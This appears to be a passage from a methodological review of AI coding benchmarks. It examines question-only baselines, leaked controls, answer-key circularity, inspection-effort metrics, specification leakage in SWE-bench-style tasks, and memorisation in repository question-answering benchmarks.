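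The selection was also partly circular. A script counted a repository as implementing the specified answer if two of the finders, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at high effort, had each chosen that answer in at least two of three runs. This rule settled 681 of the 720 labels for the full set of 48 repositories. The 98.9% accuracy was therefore measured on questions selected largely because two members of the panel had answered them correctly.

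An earlier version of the paper compared 98.9% with a question-only score, which was then 94.5%, and reported a lift of 4.4 points. Correcting the baseline accounts for a little over half of the change from +4.4 to −0.4, and scoring every question accounts for the rest.

### Lift depends on the finder

Lift varied widely between agents. One finder's accuracy was 12.9 points higher with the repositories than without, and another's was 5.9 points lower. Since all the finders saw the same repositories, lift depends on the finder as well as on the code. A finder with little general knowledge of databases and web frameworks has more to gain from seeing the repositories.

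A negative lift could mean that the repositories misled the finder. An agent working through thousands of lines may misread something it would otherwise have guessed correctly. But at least two other explanations are less worrying.

One is that scores can't exceed 100%. In the earlier version's figures, five of the 12 finders already had a question-only score of 100%: both versions of Opus 4.7, both versions of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4-mini at high effort. Their lift could only be zero or negative, and a single mistake in nearly 1,800 answers with the repositories was enough to make it negative.

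The other possibility is that the finder was right about the repository. The answer key comes from the specification, so when a builder departs from the specification, a finder that guesses the conventional design can score a point that it would lose by reading the code and reporting the actual design. Careful reading would then produce a negative lift. The earlier version's figures exclude the 23 pairs where these departures were most evident, and GPT-5.4-mini at high effort still had a lift of −2.8 points, which might suggest real misreading. However, a later check of the labels found many more departures, so it is hard to tell whether the finder misread the code.

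The finders also included the software that ran the models. Lin ran MiMo through Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, because MiMo had no suitable software of its own. MiMo's lift therefore reflects both the model and a tool designed for a different model.

### How the control leaked

Each agent's workspace was a directory inside a copy of the whole benchmark project, and in 11 of the 72 question-only runs the agent read files outside its workspace. Lin excluded those runs, which raised the baseline from 94.5% to 97.2%.

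The two averages imply that the 11 leaked runs scored only about 80%, which is surprising because one would expect outside files to help. Perhaps the agents that looked for files were the ones least able to answer without them, or perhaps the files they found were about a different repository.

Each finder had only six question-only runs, so leaked runs could change its result substantially. In the earlier version, MiMo-v2.5-pro at low effort had a lift of 34.3 points, which implies a question-only score of about 64.5%. With the leaked runs excluded, no finder has a lift above 12.9 points.

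Excluding the runs was right, because they were not question-only runs, but it may have made the baseline slightly too high. If agents tended to look outside the workspace when they were unsure, the exclusion removed the runs in which guessing would have been least accurate. Matching by finder, task and trial corrects for which agents remain, but not for this bias. If the 11 runs had scored 80% in a sealed workspace, the baseline would have stayed at 94.5% and the lift would have been about 2 points, which is still small and within the reported interval. Rerunning the 11 in isolated workspaces would show whether the exclusion raised the baseline, and Lin recommends such isolation for future runs.

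### The same questions without answer options

Lin selected the ten "low-prior" questions as the ones that general knowledge helps with least, but even these were mostly guessable. The earlier version reported 88.9% on them without a repository and 97.9% with one, though that comparison included the leaked runs and used the audited pairs for only one of the two conditions.

A more revealing check removed the answer options. Lin had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both at high effort, answer eight of the ten questions in their own words. The other two questions ask which option is inconsistent with the design, so they can't be answered without options. Lin used a fixed rule to select one repository for each of the two tasks, and MiMo-v2.5 had written both. Each finder answered each question three times with the repository and three times without it, and Lin graded the 96 answers against a rubric written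 in advance.

| Form of the question | Correct with the repository | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Free text | 38 of 48 (79%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |

The lift on these questions was zero with options and 52 points without them. The finders could evidently recognise the specified design among four descriptions far more often than they could produce it unprompted. This may be because the wording of the options gave the answer away, or because four options exclude other reasonable designs that an agent might describe. The check does not separate these explanations.

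The 96 answers are repeated attempts at only eight questions about two repositories. Treating the eight questions as the sample gives a rough 95% interval of 18 to 86 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is unclear. On four questions, two about each task, neither finder produced the specified answer without the repository. On two of those four, both finders were right every time with it. On a fifth question, the finders did slightly worse with the repository, giving two correct answers out of six compared with three without it.

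Lin's grading was not fully blind either. The grading sheet omitted the condition, but it was often obvious because only answers produced with a repository cited files. A language model that graded the same answers agreed with Lin on 82 of 96, and Lin was stricter in 12 of the 14 disagreements. A copy of the rubric was also two directories above each workspace. This is a concern given the earlier leak, but if many question-only agents had read the rubric, they would presumably have scored above 27%.

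The 52 points show that the near-zero lift on the same questions came from how Lin asked them. The repositories contained information that the finders lacked, but the multiple-choice score could not reflect it. The 52 points are not a better estimate of the benchmark's overall lift, because Lin chose these questions for being harder to guess.

### Repositories that did not implement the answer

Lin later checked the labels showing which repositories implemented which answers. A language model traced each of the 592 scored pairs back to the source code and drafted decisions on the doubtful ones, and Lin reviewed and approved those decisions. According to this check, the repository did not implement the specified answer in 195 of the pairs, about a third. Some of these repositories did something else, and in others the relevant code was missing or ambiguous.

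On those 195 pairs, finders still chose the specified answer 97.3% of the time. On the other 397, the published totals imply a rate of about 99.7%. Finders therefore gave the specified answer only 2 or 3 points more often when the repository implemented it. Most of their answers on the 195 pairs cannot have come from the code alone, since the code did not clearly support them. They probably came from general knowledge of how such systems usually work and from hints in the options, both of which were also available in the question-only condition.

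The 97.3% rate partly results from how the pairs were selected. The original labels had accepted these pairs mostly because two finders kept choosing the specified answer. Lin had already left out 23 pairs where finders more often chose something else. Including them lowers the rate to about 91%, assuming their labels were correct. Finders did respond to some departures from the specification, especially the obvious ones.

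The specified answer may also have been the best of the four options even when it was not quite true, so an "absent or ambiguous" label does not always mean that the finder ignored the code. Suppose a framework keeps its middleware in a list but runs it in the reverse of the specified order. The repository does not implement the requirement, but a finder choosing between a list, closures, a macro and borrowed types would sensibly choose the list.

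Lin graded as wrong ten of the 48 free-text answers that finders gave with the repository, but judged that all ten cited files containing code for the behaviour they described. Eight of the ten concerned three questions whose labels the later check changed. It seems that the finders had often described the repository correctly and were marked wrong because it differed from the specification. Excluding those three questions, they got 28 of 30 right with the repository and 9 of 30 without it. When given options, the same two finders had chosen the specified answer every time on the same repositories, so the options had hidden these differences.

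The relabelling also makes the specification-only score less useful as a reference. The score still shows that the questions were answerable and that the key was consistent with its source. But if only about 65% of the 615 pairs implemented the specified answer, a perfect reader of these repositories would not score 99.9%.

### What the cited files show

Lin also argued that finders used the code, citing an audit of 72 correct answers, half of them to low-prior questions. The audit checked whether the cited files and rationale supported the chosen option over the other three. Sixty-five answers were judged supported, three partly supported, and four unsupported or based mainly on general knowledge. Nearly all of the supported or partly supported answers cited source files, and none relied mainly on tests.

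The relabelling undermines this result too. Of the 65 supported answers, 23 concern pairs where the later check found that the repository did not implement the answer. Excluding them leaves 42 of the 72 answers both supported and unaffected by the relabelling. According to the audit, the code for those 23 distinguished the specified answer from the alternatives, but according to the relabelling it did not implement that answer, so at least one of the two must be wrong in most of these cases. If the audit could detect missing support, relabelled pairs should make up a smaller share of the supported answers than of all the scored pairs. They make up about 35% of the supported answers and 33% of all the scored pairs, so the audit apparently did not detect it. This comparison is rough because the sample was not a simple random one.

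Even an accurate citation would not show that the finder used the file to reach its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes "post-rationalization", in which a model produces an answer from prior knowledge and then searches the documents it was given for something to cite. For example, a finder could start from the assumption that middleware is kept in a list, then find the list and cite the right file.

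Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured a form of this in question answering. They had a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage it had not cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary.

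The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of sentences on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth based on web pages. The added words caused the change, because the context was otherwise identical to the original, where the model did not cite that passage for that sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, and their citations were no more faithful.

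These rates do not apply directly to Lin's finders, which were much stronger models that explored whole repositories. But they show why an audit of citations cannot replace a control, because an audit can establish that evidence for an answer exists but not that the agent would have answered differently without it.

### Inspection effort as a substitute

Because the scores are saturated, Lin stops using accuracy to compare repositories and instead requires each repository to allow finders to answer correctly and consistently. Among those that do, Lin compares how much the finders had to inspect, on the view that less inspection means a clearer repository.

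The unit is bytes of new material. It counts the text that a finder's tools return from the repository, plus the search and read commands that it writes, but not text that it has already seen. For each finder and task, Lin averages the bytes over runs in which every scored answer was correct, and divides one builder's average by the lowest average for any builder:

effort ratio = bytes for this builder's repositories / bytes for the least demanding builder's repositories

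A builder's score, R_b, is the geometric mean of these ratios over finders and tasks. Suppose one finder reads 120 kilobytes of a builder's code and another reads 96, and each would need to read only 80 for the builder whose code requires the least reading. The ratios are then 1.5 and 1.2, and the score is √(1.5 × 1.2), or about 1.34. Each finder is compared only with itself, so a finder that habitually reads more does not distort the result.

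The scores for builders and finders at high reasoning effort were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Builder | Database | Web framework |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (1.00 to 1.20) | 1.01 (1.00 to 1.01) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.35 (1.16 to 1.61) | 1.30 (1.27 to 1.33) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.65 (1.46 to 1.89) | 1.39 (1.21 to 1.54) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.57 (1.26 to 1.94) | 1.59 (1.50 to 1.72) |
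| MiMo-v2.5 | 1.89 (1.63 to 2.28) | 1.42 (1.33 to 1.56) |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | 1.98 (1.76 to 2.23) | No repository compiled |

Effort clearly separates the builders, unlike accuracy. Finders read 30% to 35% more in GPT-5.4-mini's repositories than in the least demanding ones, and almost twice as much in MiMo-v2.5-pro's database. Different finders also tended to rank the builders in a similar order, which indicates that effort reflects real differences between the repositories. Agreement was weaker among low-effort finders on the database.

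*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) independently supports the general idea that effort can vary with code quality when success does not. It gave agents the same tasks on cleaner and messier versions of the same code. The agents succeeded about equally often (91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code), but on the cleaner code they used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned to files they had already edited 34% less often.

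But those agents had to complete a task in the code, while Lin's finders only had to choose an answer that they could mostly have guessed. The requirement that every answer be correct is meant to ensure that a finder understood the design from the bytes it read, but it can't ensure this for a finder that scores 100% from the questions alone. Such a finder could open one file, choose the conventional designs and record a perfect run with very little effort. The bytes then measure how much the agent chose to check before answering, rather than how much it needed to read.

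Checking may also be quicker in clear code, since an agent that expects a list of middleware will confirm it sooner if the list is easy to find. This might explain why finders broadly agree. But on the relabelled pairs there was often nothing to confirm. If a finder stopped early there and gave the conventional answer, the repository would be scored as easy to read on a point where it did not implement the design.

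Repository size is another possible explanation, because Lin's formula does not adjust for it and an agent that reads most of the files will retrieve more bytes from a longer repository. Lin describes the repositories by OpenAI's models as more concise, with flatter layouts and shorter README files, and those by the Claude models as having longer explanations and fuller comments. The measure could therefore penalise documentation, since a README that explains the architecture adds to the byte count of any finder that reads it, even though it may be the quickest way to understand the design.

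Effort also varies a lot between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that when the same agent attempted the same coding problem four times, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and using more tokens did not bring more success. Lin reduces this noise by averaging over trials, repositories and finders. However, each builder wrote only two repositories per task, and the intervals treat these as fixed. The intervals therefore show how much the scores depend on the choice of finders, but not whether GPT-5.5 would write equally economical code a third time.

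The low-prior questions would be a natural test of the effort measure, but Lin recorded effort only for whole runs of 15 questions, not for each question. A better test would record effort on free-text questions, where the finders needed the code, and check whether the builders rank in the same order. The existing free-text check cannot rank builders because it used one repository per task, both from the same model. Until someone runs that better test, the effort scores show only that finders read less in some repositories, not that those repositories are clearer.

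### Rules for new questions

Lin proposes admission rules for future task sets, to be fixed before anyone evaluates a builder on them. Language models may draft the specifications, questions and wrong options, but a question enters the set only after screening with a question-only run and a free-text run, and after a person has reviewed its answer. The free-text screen matters because all eight questions in Lin's check would have looked equally guessable with options, while their free-text scores without a repository ranged from zero to five out of six.

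The most promising rule is to vary the correct answer. Lin would write several equally plausible versions of each specification, so that the conventional design is not always correct. For example, some builders might have to keep middleware in a list, and others might have to assemble it with a compile-time macro. If two versions are used equally often, an agent that always gives the same answer will be right only half the time. The agent can still use general knowledge to identify sensible designs, but not to work out which one this builder was asked for.

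This works only if builders follow the less conventional specifications. They have much the same habits as the finders, so they may revert to the usual design. Someone would therefore have to determine what each repository does from its code, without using the finders' answers, which the original labels relied on.

Anyone who writes a new question set must also record how they drafted the questions and chose the wrong options. Lin did not do this for the existing set, so no one can now trace why its correct options are so easy to recognise. Each new set needs its own baselines and check of the finders, because a finder may lack the relevant general knowledge on one subject but have plenty on another. This will limit how many sets anyone can run, since the original experiment used more than 1.1 billion tokens for only 30 questions.

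## What a specification gives away by itself

Lin's plan to vary the correct answer depends on agents following a specification even when it differs from their habits. An experiment to test this must keep the agents the same, change the specification, and include a run with no specification. The experiment can serve as a reference condition, like Lin's 99.9% specification-only score, or as a leakage test.

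### Agreement without a specification

Grynets and colleagues require the no-specification control in their Oracle-to-PostgreSQL benchmark. The benchmark measures the implementers' agreement on 75 pieces of code. It also tests whether each translation loads into a fresh PostgreSQL database without errors and, on separate code, whether the translation produces the same data as a live Oracle database. Both tests use running databases rather than another model's judgment.

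| Measure | No specification | Full specification |
|---|---|---|
| Loads without errors, two implementers | 72.0% | 97.3% |
| Loads without errors, three implementers | 60.0% | 88.0% |
| Agreement, two implementers | 83.2% | 79.7% |
| Agreement, three implementers | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| Data probes that match Oracle | 19 of 42 | 19 of 42 |

With two or three implementers, the specification helped the code load but had no visible effect on agreement, presumably because the models had learned the same habits from much the same public code. For instance, Oracle's DATE type stores times to the second, so PostgreSQL's timestamp(0) is the natural replacement. In a pilot on three sample databases, all the models made the choices the specification called for, and so did ora2pg, a conventional migration tool that never received the specification.

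Agreement between implementers can easily be mistaken for a success of the specification. In an early run, they agreed on 97% of error codes even though a setup mistake had withheld the documents on procedural code, including the error-code rules. The specification therefore could not have caused any of that agreement.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the models obeyed a rule, because they can all ignore it in the same way. In another experiment, Grynets and colleagues moved one rule about text parameters around the specification without changing its wording. The models' output matched the rule 19% of the time when the rule was absent, 23% when it was in a closing paragraph, and 42% when it was a row in the main table of data types. Putting it in both places gave 34%. One implementer accounted for nearly all the improvement, while the other stayed between 3% and 6%. This is discouraging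 for Lin's plan, since builders may well ignore an unconventional requirement even when it is prominent.

Some rules did harm. An example in the specification led the implementers to write 10 invalid type declarations, which a score for following the specification would have counted as a success. They wrote none without the example.

Although the data scores were equal, the reasons for failure changed too. With the specification, the number of probes that returned wrong data fell from 11 to 7, but the number that failed because a database object was missing rose from 2 to 6. The sample of 42 probes is too small to rule out a moderate effect on correctness in either direction.

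When Grynets and colleagues reran identical conditions on 25 pieces of code, the difference in agreement between the two conditions typically varied by 14.4 points. The changes in agreement in the table are well within that noise, but the 25-point improvement in loading is larger than the variation of about 13 points they found for that measure.

### When one condition reaches 100%

A specification should matter more when it contains requirements that a model would not guess. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) studied such a case in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*. A model wrote a small Python function from a short description, another model wrote tests for it, and the first model repaired the function if it failed them. A hidden, hand-written test suite then checked the final code.

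In one condition, the test writer received a specification written as a list of rules. In the other, it received only the description and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. On the eight main tasks, 100% of the functions ended up correct with the rules and 60% without them.

The 100% mostly reflects how easy the tasks were. Each involved one short function with four or five rules, and harder functions would have produced a lower score. Haeri and Ghelichi acknowledge this and therefore emphasise the paired difference of 40 points. Both conditions started from the same drafts, 38% of which were already correct, so the difference is not due to one condition receiving better drafts.

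Pairing doesn't remove the ceiling, however. Haeri and Ghelichi repeated the comparison with three sizes of Claude model and found a difference of 38 points each time. That difference couldn't have been larger, because every model scored 62% without the rules and the maximum of 100% with them. Four new tasks on which neither condition reached its limit provide more convincing evidence. The scores there were 61% and 25%, a difference of 36 points.

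Nine of the 18 tasks of this kind showed a difference between the conditions, and all nine favoured the rules. If the rules made no difference, the chance of all nine favouring them would be 1 in 512. On eight other tasks, where the algorithm was the hard part, the models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts, so there were no errors for better tests to catch.

Haeri and Ghelichi argue that the rules did not simply tell the test writer what the hidden suite would check, because the suite was broader than the rules and tests based on the rules caught only 9 of 12 bugs on the new tasks. For example, one rule required a chunk size of at least 1. The test writer tried 0, which already raised an error, and missed the bug that appeared at −1.

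This shows that the rules and the hidden suite were not identical, but the rules still supplied information that the descriptions lacked. One task was to format a duration as text, and its rules included omitting units equal to zero. Skill at testing could not reveal this preference. Without the rule, the test writer expected "1h 0m 0s", and the repair loop changed the code to match, although the right answer was "1h".

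Test writers given the rules as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 of 30 buggy drafts, while those that planned their tests carefully but had no specification caught 2. The experiment therefore measures the value of the missing requirements. The specification serves as a reference condition, showing that the test writer could catch these bugs when told what the code should do.

### Judging a specification by its length

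Language models also judge specifications, and their scores need controls too. Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych (2026) built 494 records for *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration*. Each record paired a short piece of Oracle code with a description of one to three sentences. Most descriptions contained one deliberate defect, such as an omitted branch or an unsupported claim. Three models read each pair and reported any defects.

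The main results cover 247 held-out records, of which 190 had a defect and 57 were clean. A program that always reports a defect is right on 190 of the 247, or 77%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of defective records that a judge flags and the share of clean records that it accepts:

balanced accuracy of always reporting a defect = (190/190 + 0/57) / 2 = 0.50

A second simple rule, which flagged any description shorter than a threshold number of characters, did much better. The study set a separate threshold for each of the 19 aspects of quality under test, using the other half of the data. The rule uses neither the code nor the words of the description.

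| Judge | Defects flagged (of 190) | Clean records accepted (of 57) | Raw accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports a defect | 190 | 0 | 77% | 0.50 |
| Length rule | 182 | 46 | 92% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 188 | 43 | 94% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 189 | 45 | 95% | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 190 | 35 | 91% | 0.81 |

The length rule works because many of the defects came from deleting something. It works less well where the defect adds or replaces text. Every model accepted all six clean records used to test for invented names, while the length rule accepted three.

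A tie with the length rule would prove that a judge can score high on this benchmark without reading the code, but not that the models failed to read it. The models are unlikely to have used the same shortcut, because they saw one record at a time and had no labelled examples from which to learn a length threshold. DeepSeek was also right on 19 records that the length rule got wrong, and wrong on 13 that the rule got right.

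Those 32 records don't show a tie either. In the paired calculation, DeepSeek's raw accuracy is 2.4 points higher than the length rule's, with a margin of error of 4.5 points, so DeepSeek could be anywhere from about 2 points worse to about 7 points better.

The models' explanations are better evidence than their verdicts. On about 77% of the defective records, the first defect each model reported was of the right type, out of ten possible types for each aspect of quality. A random guess would be right about 10% of the time, and the length rule cannot name a type. But some defects, such as an ambiguous sentence, are visible without the code. Running the same models on the descriptions alone would show how much the code contributed, but the study did not do this.

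The researchers did fix a more direct leak. The original record identifiers contained the labels, so they stopped sending identifiers to the models. They then changed every label and confirmed that the models' inputs stayed exactly the same.

### Modelling a system or reciting its paper

A model may have learned a specification of a famous system in training, even if the prompt doesn't include it. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the source code of eleven real systems and asked for a formal description of each in TLA+, a language for specifying which state changes a system allows. One was Etcd, a data store whose servers coordinate through a published protocol called Raft.

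The benchmark's developers describe one of their early attempts in an article for SIGOPS, a professional group for operating-systems research. Claude wrote a polished description of Etcd that passed the syntax checks and ran without trouble, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the Raft paper and reflected very little of Etcd's own code.

A question-only baseline could show whether a model can write such a description without seeing the code. SysMoBench instead checks the description against the system's actual behaviour, which can differ from the textbook version. The developers record the system as it runs and divide the record into steps, each made up of an action and the states before and after it. A program then tests whether the model's description allows each step.

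In the coordination service ZooKeeper, for example, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server during an election. Claude Sonnet's description added each new vote to a set and kept the old one, a common pattern in textbooks. If a server changes its vote, the description holds two votes from it, while the real system holds one. The description is valid TLA+, but the check finds the mismatch at that step.

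In the 2026 results that SIGOPS published, leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the recorded behaviour and 41% on satisfying properties that the system should always have, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock. A benchmark that tested only syntax would have been saturated, and a model could have passed it by reciting a memorized specification. The developers' own agent, Specula, now gets full marks for both behaviour and properties, so the current tasks can no longer measure improvement in the best tools.

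The method can detect a model reciting the textbook only where the recorded runs include behaviour that differs from it. In one set of runs, the system never used a particular kind of lock, so the method could not check that part of the description. Cheng and colleagues do not object to models having seen the source code in training, because human engineers also study a system before they model it. That seems reasonable here, since a model's memory would help it pass the check only if it included the real code, not just the paper.

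### Hints that contain the solution

A related problem in coding benchmarks is that the tests may require details missing from the task description. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a task to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description. A programmer could solve the problem correctly and still fail by giving the function a different name.

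To prevent this, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) added written requirements and a description of the expected interface to its tasks. Without these additions, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 solved far fewer tasks. The paper attributes the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. But scores would also have dropped if the additions contained part of the solution.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) tries to separate the two explanations, starting with which names a task must disclose. A name matters to the tests only if it passes between them and the solution:

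needed names = (defined in the new code and used in the new tests) or (defined in the new tests and used in the new code)

The function `get_annotation` meets the first condition. An internal helper function that the tests never use meets neither condition, so a programmer can give it any name or leave it out.

On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this rule selected an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 for an automated imitation of the benchmark's own method. About half of the tasks needed no names. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 77 tasks with no hints, 91 with the needed names and 95 with the longer lists. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 11, 17 and 29 in the same conditions. The extra names helped DeepSeek much more, perhaps because a list of everything the original programmer changed outlines the solution.

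The hints also differ in how much they reveal about each name. For example, one task asks for a function that finds a suitable language setting on a computer. A bare declaration gives the function's name, file and inputs. The full hint, which is 13 times as long, also gives the shell command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A language model that had seen the reference solution wrote these fuller descriptions.

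DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 68 tasks with different amounts of information about the needed names:

| Information supplied | Tasks solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10.3% |
| Names | 15 | 22.1% |
| Declarations | 20 | 29.4% |
| Names and descriptions | 29 | 42.6% |
| Declarations and descriptions | 49 | 72.1% |

Removing the descriptions from the fullest hints lowered the score by 43 points, and removing the declarations as well lowered it by another 19. The evidence doesn't clearly show that the first drop measures the effect of spoilers and the second the effect of guesswork. In another experiment on the same tasks, DeepSeek scored 27.9% instead of 72.1% when given the same kinds of information in a different layout. GPT 5.6 Luna did better with declarations alone (73.5%) than with descriptions added (57.4%). Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so chance may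 account for some of these differences, though the gap between 72.1% and 27.9% is large to explain that way.

The study also had a language model rate each piece of information from 0 to 3 for how hard it would be to work out and how much of the solution it revealed. The longest descriptions scored 1.82 for difficulty and 1.81 for disclosure, while names scored 1.88 and 0. Names scored 0 for disclosure because the rating instructions define a name as revealing nothing. Judging by the difficulty scores, the descriptions seem to contain details almost as hard to guess as the names, so removing them may also bring back some guesswork.

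Disclosing names cannot fix every unfair test, since tests can also check behaviour the task doesn't describe. In an example from OpenAI, the original programmer fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task describes only one. The tests check all three, so a model that fixes only the described fault will fail.

### How much a task should state

A specification that omits required details can reward memory as well as penalise good solutions. One task in SWE-bench Verified requires a parameter called `edit_only` without clearly asking for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that had never seen that version would have had to guess it.

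The most helpful information in a specification is often the closest to the answer. *SWE-Bench+* found complete solutions in some issue descriptions. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) reports that removing most parts of a bug report made little difference to agents' success, but removing suggested fixes reduced it, especially when the report also lacked clues to the fault's location.

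In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reviewers draw a sensible line between ambiguity that a programmer could resolve by studying nearby code and requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. A fair task must state the requirements that nobody could infer if its tests enforce them, but it can leave the resolvable ambiguity in place, because working out a project's conventions is part of the job. The audit estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, through overly strict tests, missing requirements and other faults, even though people had added requirements to make the tasks fairer.

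Sometimes a detail is both necessary to pass the tests and part of the solution, such as the exact error that a function should raise. Designers can change the test so that it doesn't depend on that detail. If any clear error would serve the user, the test should accept any clear error, and if the program already has a public interface, the test can use that instead of importing a new function. Test writers should also be careful about their own guesses. In a side experiment by Haeri and Ghelichi, test writers without the rules rejected correct code in 33% of checks. For instance, they assumed that converting column number 0 to a spreadsheet letter must raise an error, but the reference program returned an empty string.

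Designers can check for both faults before they publish a task. An adversarial auditor like the one in *SWE-Proof* can catch a description that reveals too much. Reviewers can also read the failed solutions from solvers that had both the description and the repository. If some of those solutions are correct, the description gives too little detail or the tests are too strict.

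## Existing code and documents withheld

Lin's agents could not have memorized the repositories they inspected, because other agents had just written them. Most benchmarks use older material, such as United Nations reports or the code of Django, a popular Python web framework, so a high score may reflect memorization as much as reading.

### Ten Python projects with and without the code

Zhang and colleagues built *Code-QA-Bench* to measure how much models already know about well-known projects. Claude Opus 4.6 explored each repository, wrote a detailed answer about some part of the code, and then wrote a short question to match. One question is how the testing framework pytest handles errors during clean-up after a test. To score full marks, a model has to explain that pytest runs every clean-up function, starting with the most recently added, even if some fail, and then combines the errors.

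Four models answered 528 questions of this kind. An automated auditor had cut the reference answers down to claims that the code alone supports. The models also answered 100 questions whose reference answers came from the documentation. The code-only repositories lacked comments and documentation but kept the names of functions and variables. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the total divided by 15 gives a score between 0 and 1. The averages over the four models were:

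| Questions | No repository | Code only | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| 528 answerable from code | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |
| 100 that need documentation | 0.629 | 0.860 | 0.931 |

The paper's headline figure for the benefit of seeing the code is 0.23, which comes from the 100 documentation questions (0.860 − 0.629). On the main set, the gain is about 0.36 (0.857 − 0.500). The larger figure is the better measure of what code contributes, because the code-only repositories lack some of the information needed to answer the documentation questions.

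The gain from access to the code on the main set ranged from 0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.45 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek and Claude scored almost the same with the code (0.892 and 0.891), but without it DeepSeek scored 0.442 and Claude 0.560. Claude may have retained more about these projects from training. It also wrote the reference answers, which may have helped it predict their contents.

The judge gives partial credit, so a score of 0.500 does not mean that the models got half the questions right. A vague but plausible answer earns some credit, and the usual correction for guessing can't be applied because nobody has measured what an uninformed answer would score. The spread of scores is easier to interpret. Without a repository, 87% to 97% of a model's answers scored below 0.70, compared with 1% to 15% when it had the code. Most of the questions therefore seem to need the repository.

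Documentation added only 0.006 on the main set. This was almost guaranteed, because the auditor had already removed anything that the code could not support, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is partly self-confirming. On the other 100 questions, documentation added 0.071, which may understate its value because the models could still remember Django's documentation after it was deleted from the disk. The models scored 0.860 from code alone on questions written to need documentation, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they inferred much of the missing information from the structure of the code. But the same models scored 0.629 with no repository at all, so they may have remembered some of it instead. Repeating the comparison on an obscure project would help distinguish inference from memory.

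### Does the judge reward name-dropping?

The specificity grade depends on whether an answer mentions particular files, functions or classes. A model without the repository can still name Django's files from memory or invent some, and any mistakes count only against the accuracy grade. This could inflate the question-only scores.

Zhang and colleagues give the separate grades for the 100 documentation questions. Averaged over the four models, they are:

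| Grade (out of 5) | No repository | Code only | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Completeness | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Specificity | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Specificity is the highest of the three grades in every condition. Leaving it out lowers the question-only score from 0.63 to 0.57, so the judge does give credit for mentioning specific names. But it also lowers the code-only score from 0.86 to 0.80, so the gain from seeing the code stays at 0.23. Zhang and colleagues likewise report that leaving out specificity changes this gain by less than 3%.

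The choice of grades matters more for documentation. Specificity cannot improve further once a model has the code, so including it dilutes the improvement in the other two grades. Documentation adds about 0.11 on accuracy and completeness alone, compared with 0.07 on all three grades.

### Measuring memory or avoiding it

Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose famous projects and measured what models knew about them. SWE-QA-Pro, a benchmark with the same four types of question, tries to prevent models from relying on such knowledge. It draws 260 questions from 26 little-known repositories and drops any question that a model can answer without tools. According to Zhang and colleagues, this filtering showed that many existing questions about repositories can be answered without looking at the repository.

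Filtering makes more of the benchmark score depend on the repository and leaves more room for repository access to raise it. However, it also removes questions that a good programmer could work out without the repository, and developers do ask such questions. The filter reflects only what the filtering models knew at the time. A later model may know the answers to some of the remaining questions, so each new model still needs its own question-only run.

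Measuring memory keeps all the questions and gives an up-to-date baseline, but it doesn't make the questions harder. Three of the four models scored above 0.87 on the main set of *Code-QA-Bench* from the code alone, which leaves little room to separate better models. A designer can do both by choosing obscure repositories and publishing the question-only scores.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue

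To fix a SWE-bench issue, a model must first find the file to change, which should require access to the repository. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the issue text and asked for the path of the faulty file. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on issues from repositories outside SWE-bench.

The 53% suggests how well a model can do without having seen the benchmark. For example, an issue about a misplaced legend in the plotting library matplotlib points fairly clearly to a file called `legend.py`. The further 23 points may come from memory of the benchmark's issues and fixes, but SWE-bench uses some of the best-known Python projects, and a model could know how Django arranges its files without remembering any particular bug. The issues may also differ in how clearly they indicate the right file. Comparing old and new issues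 from the same repository is a cleaner test because the file layout stays nearly constant.

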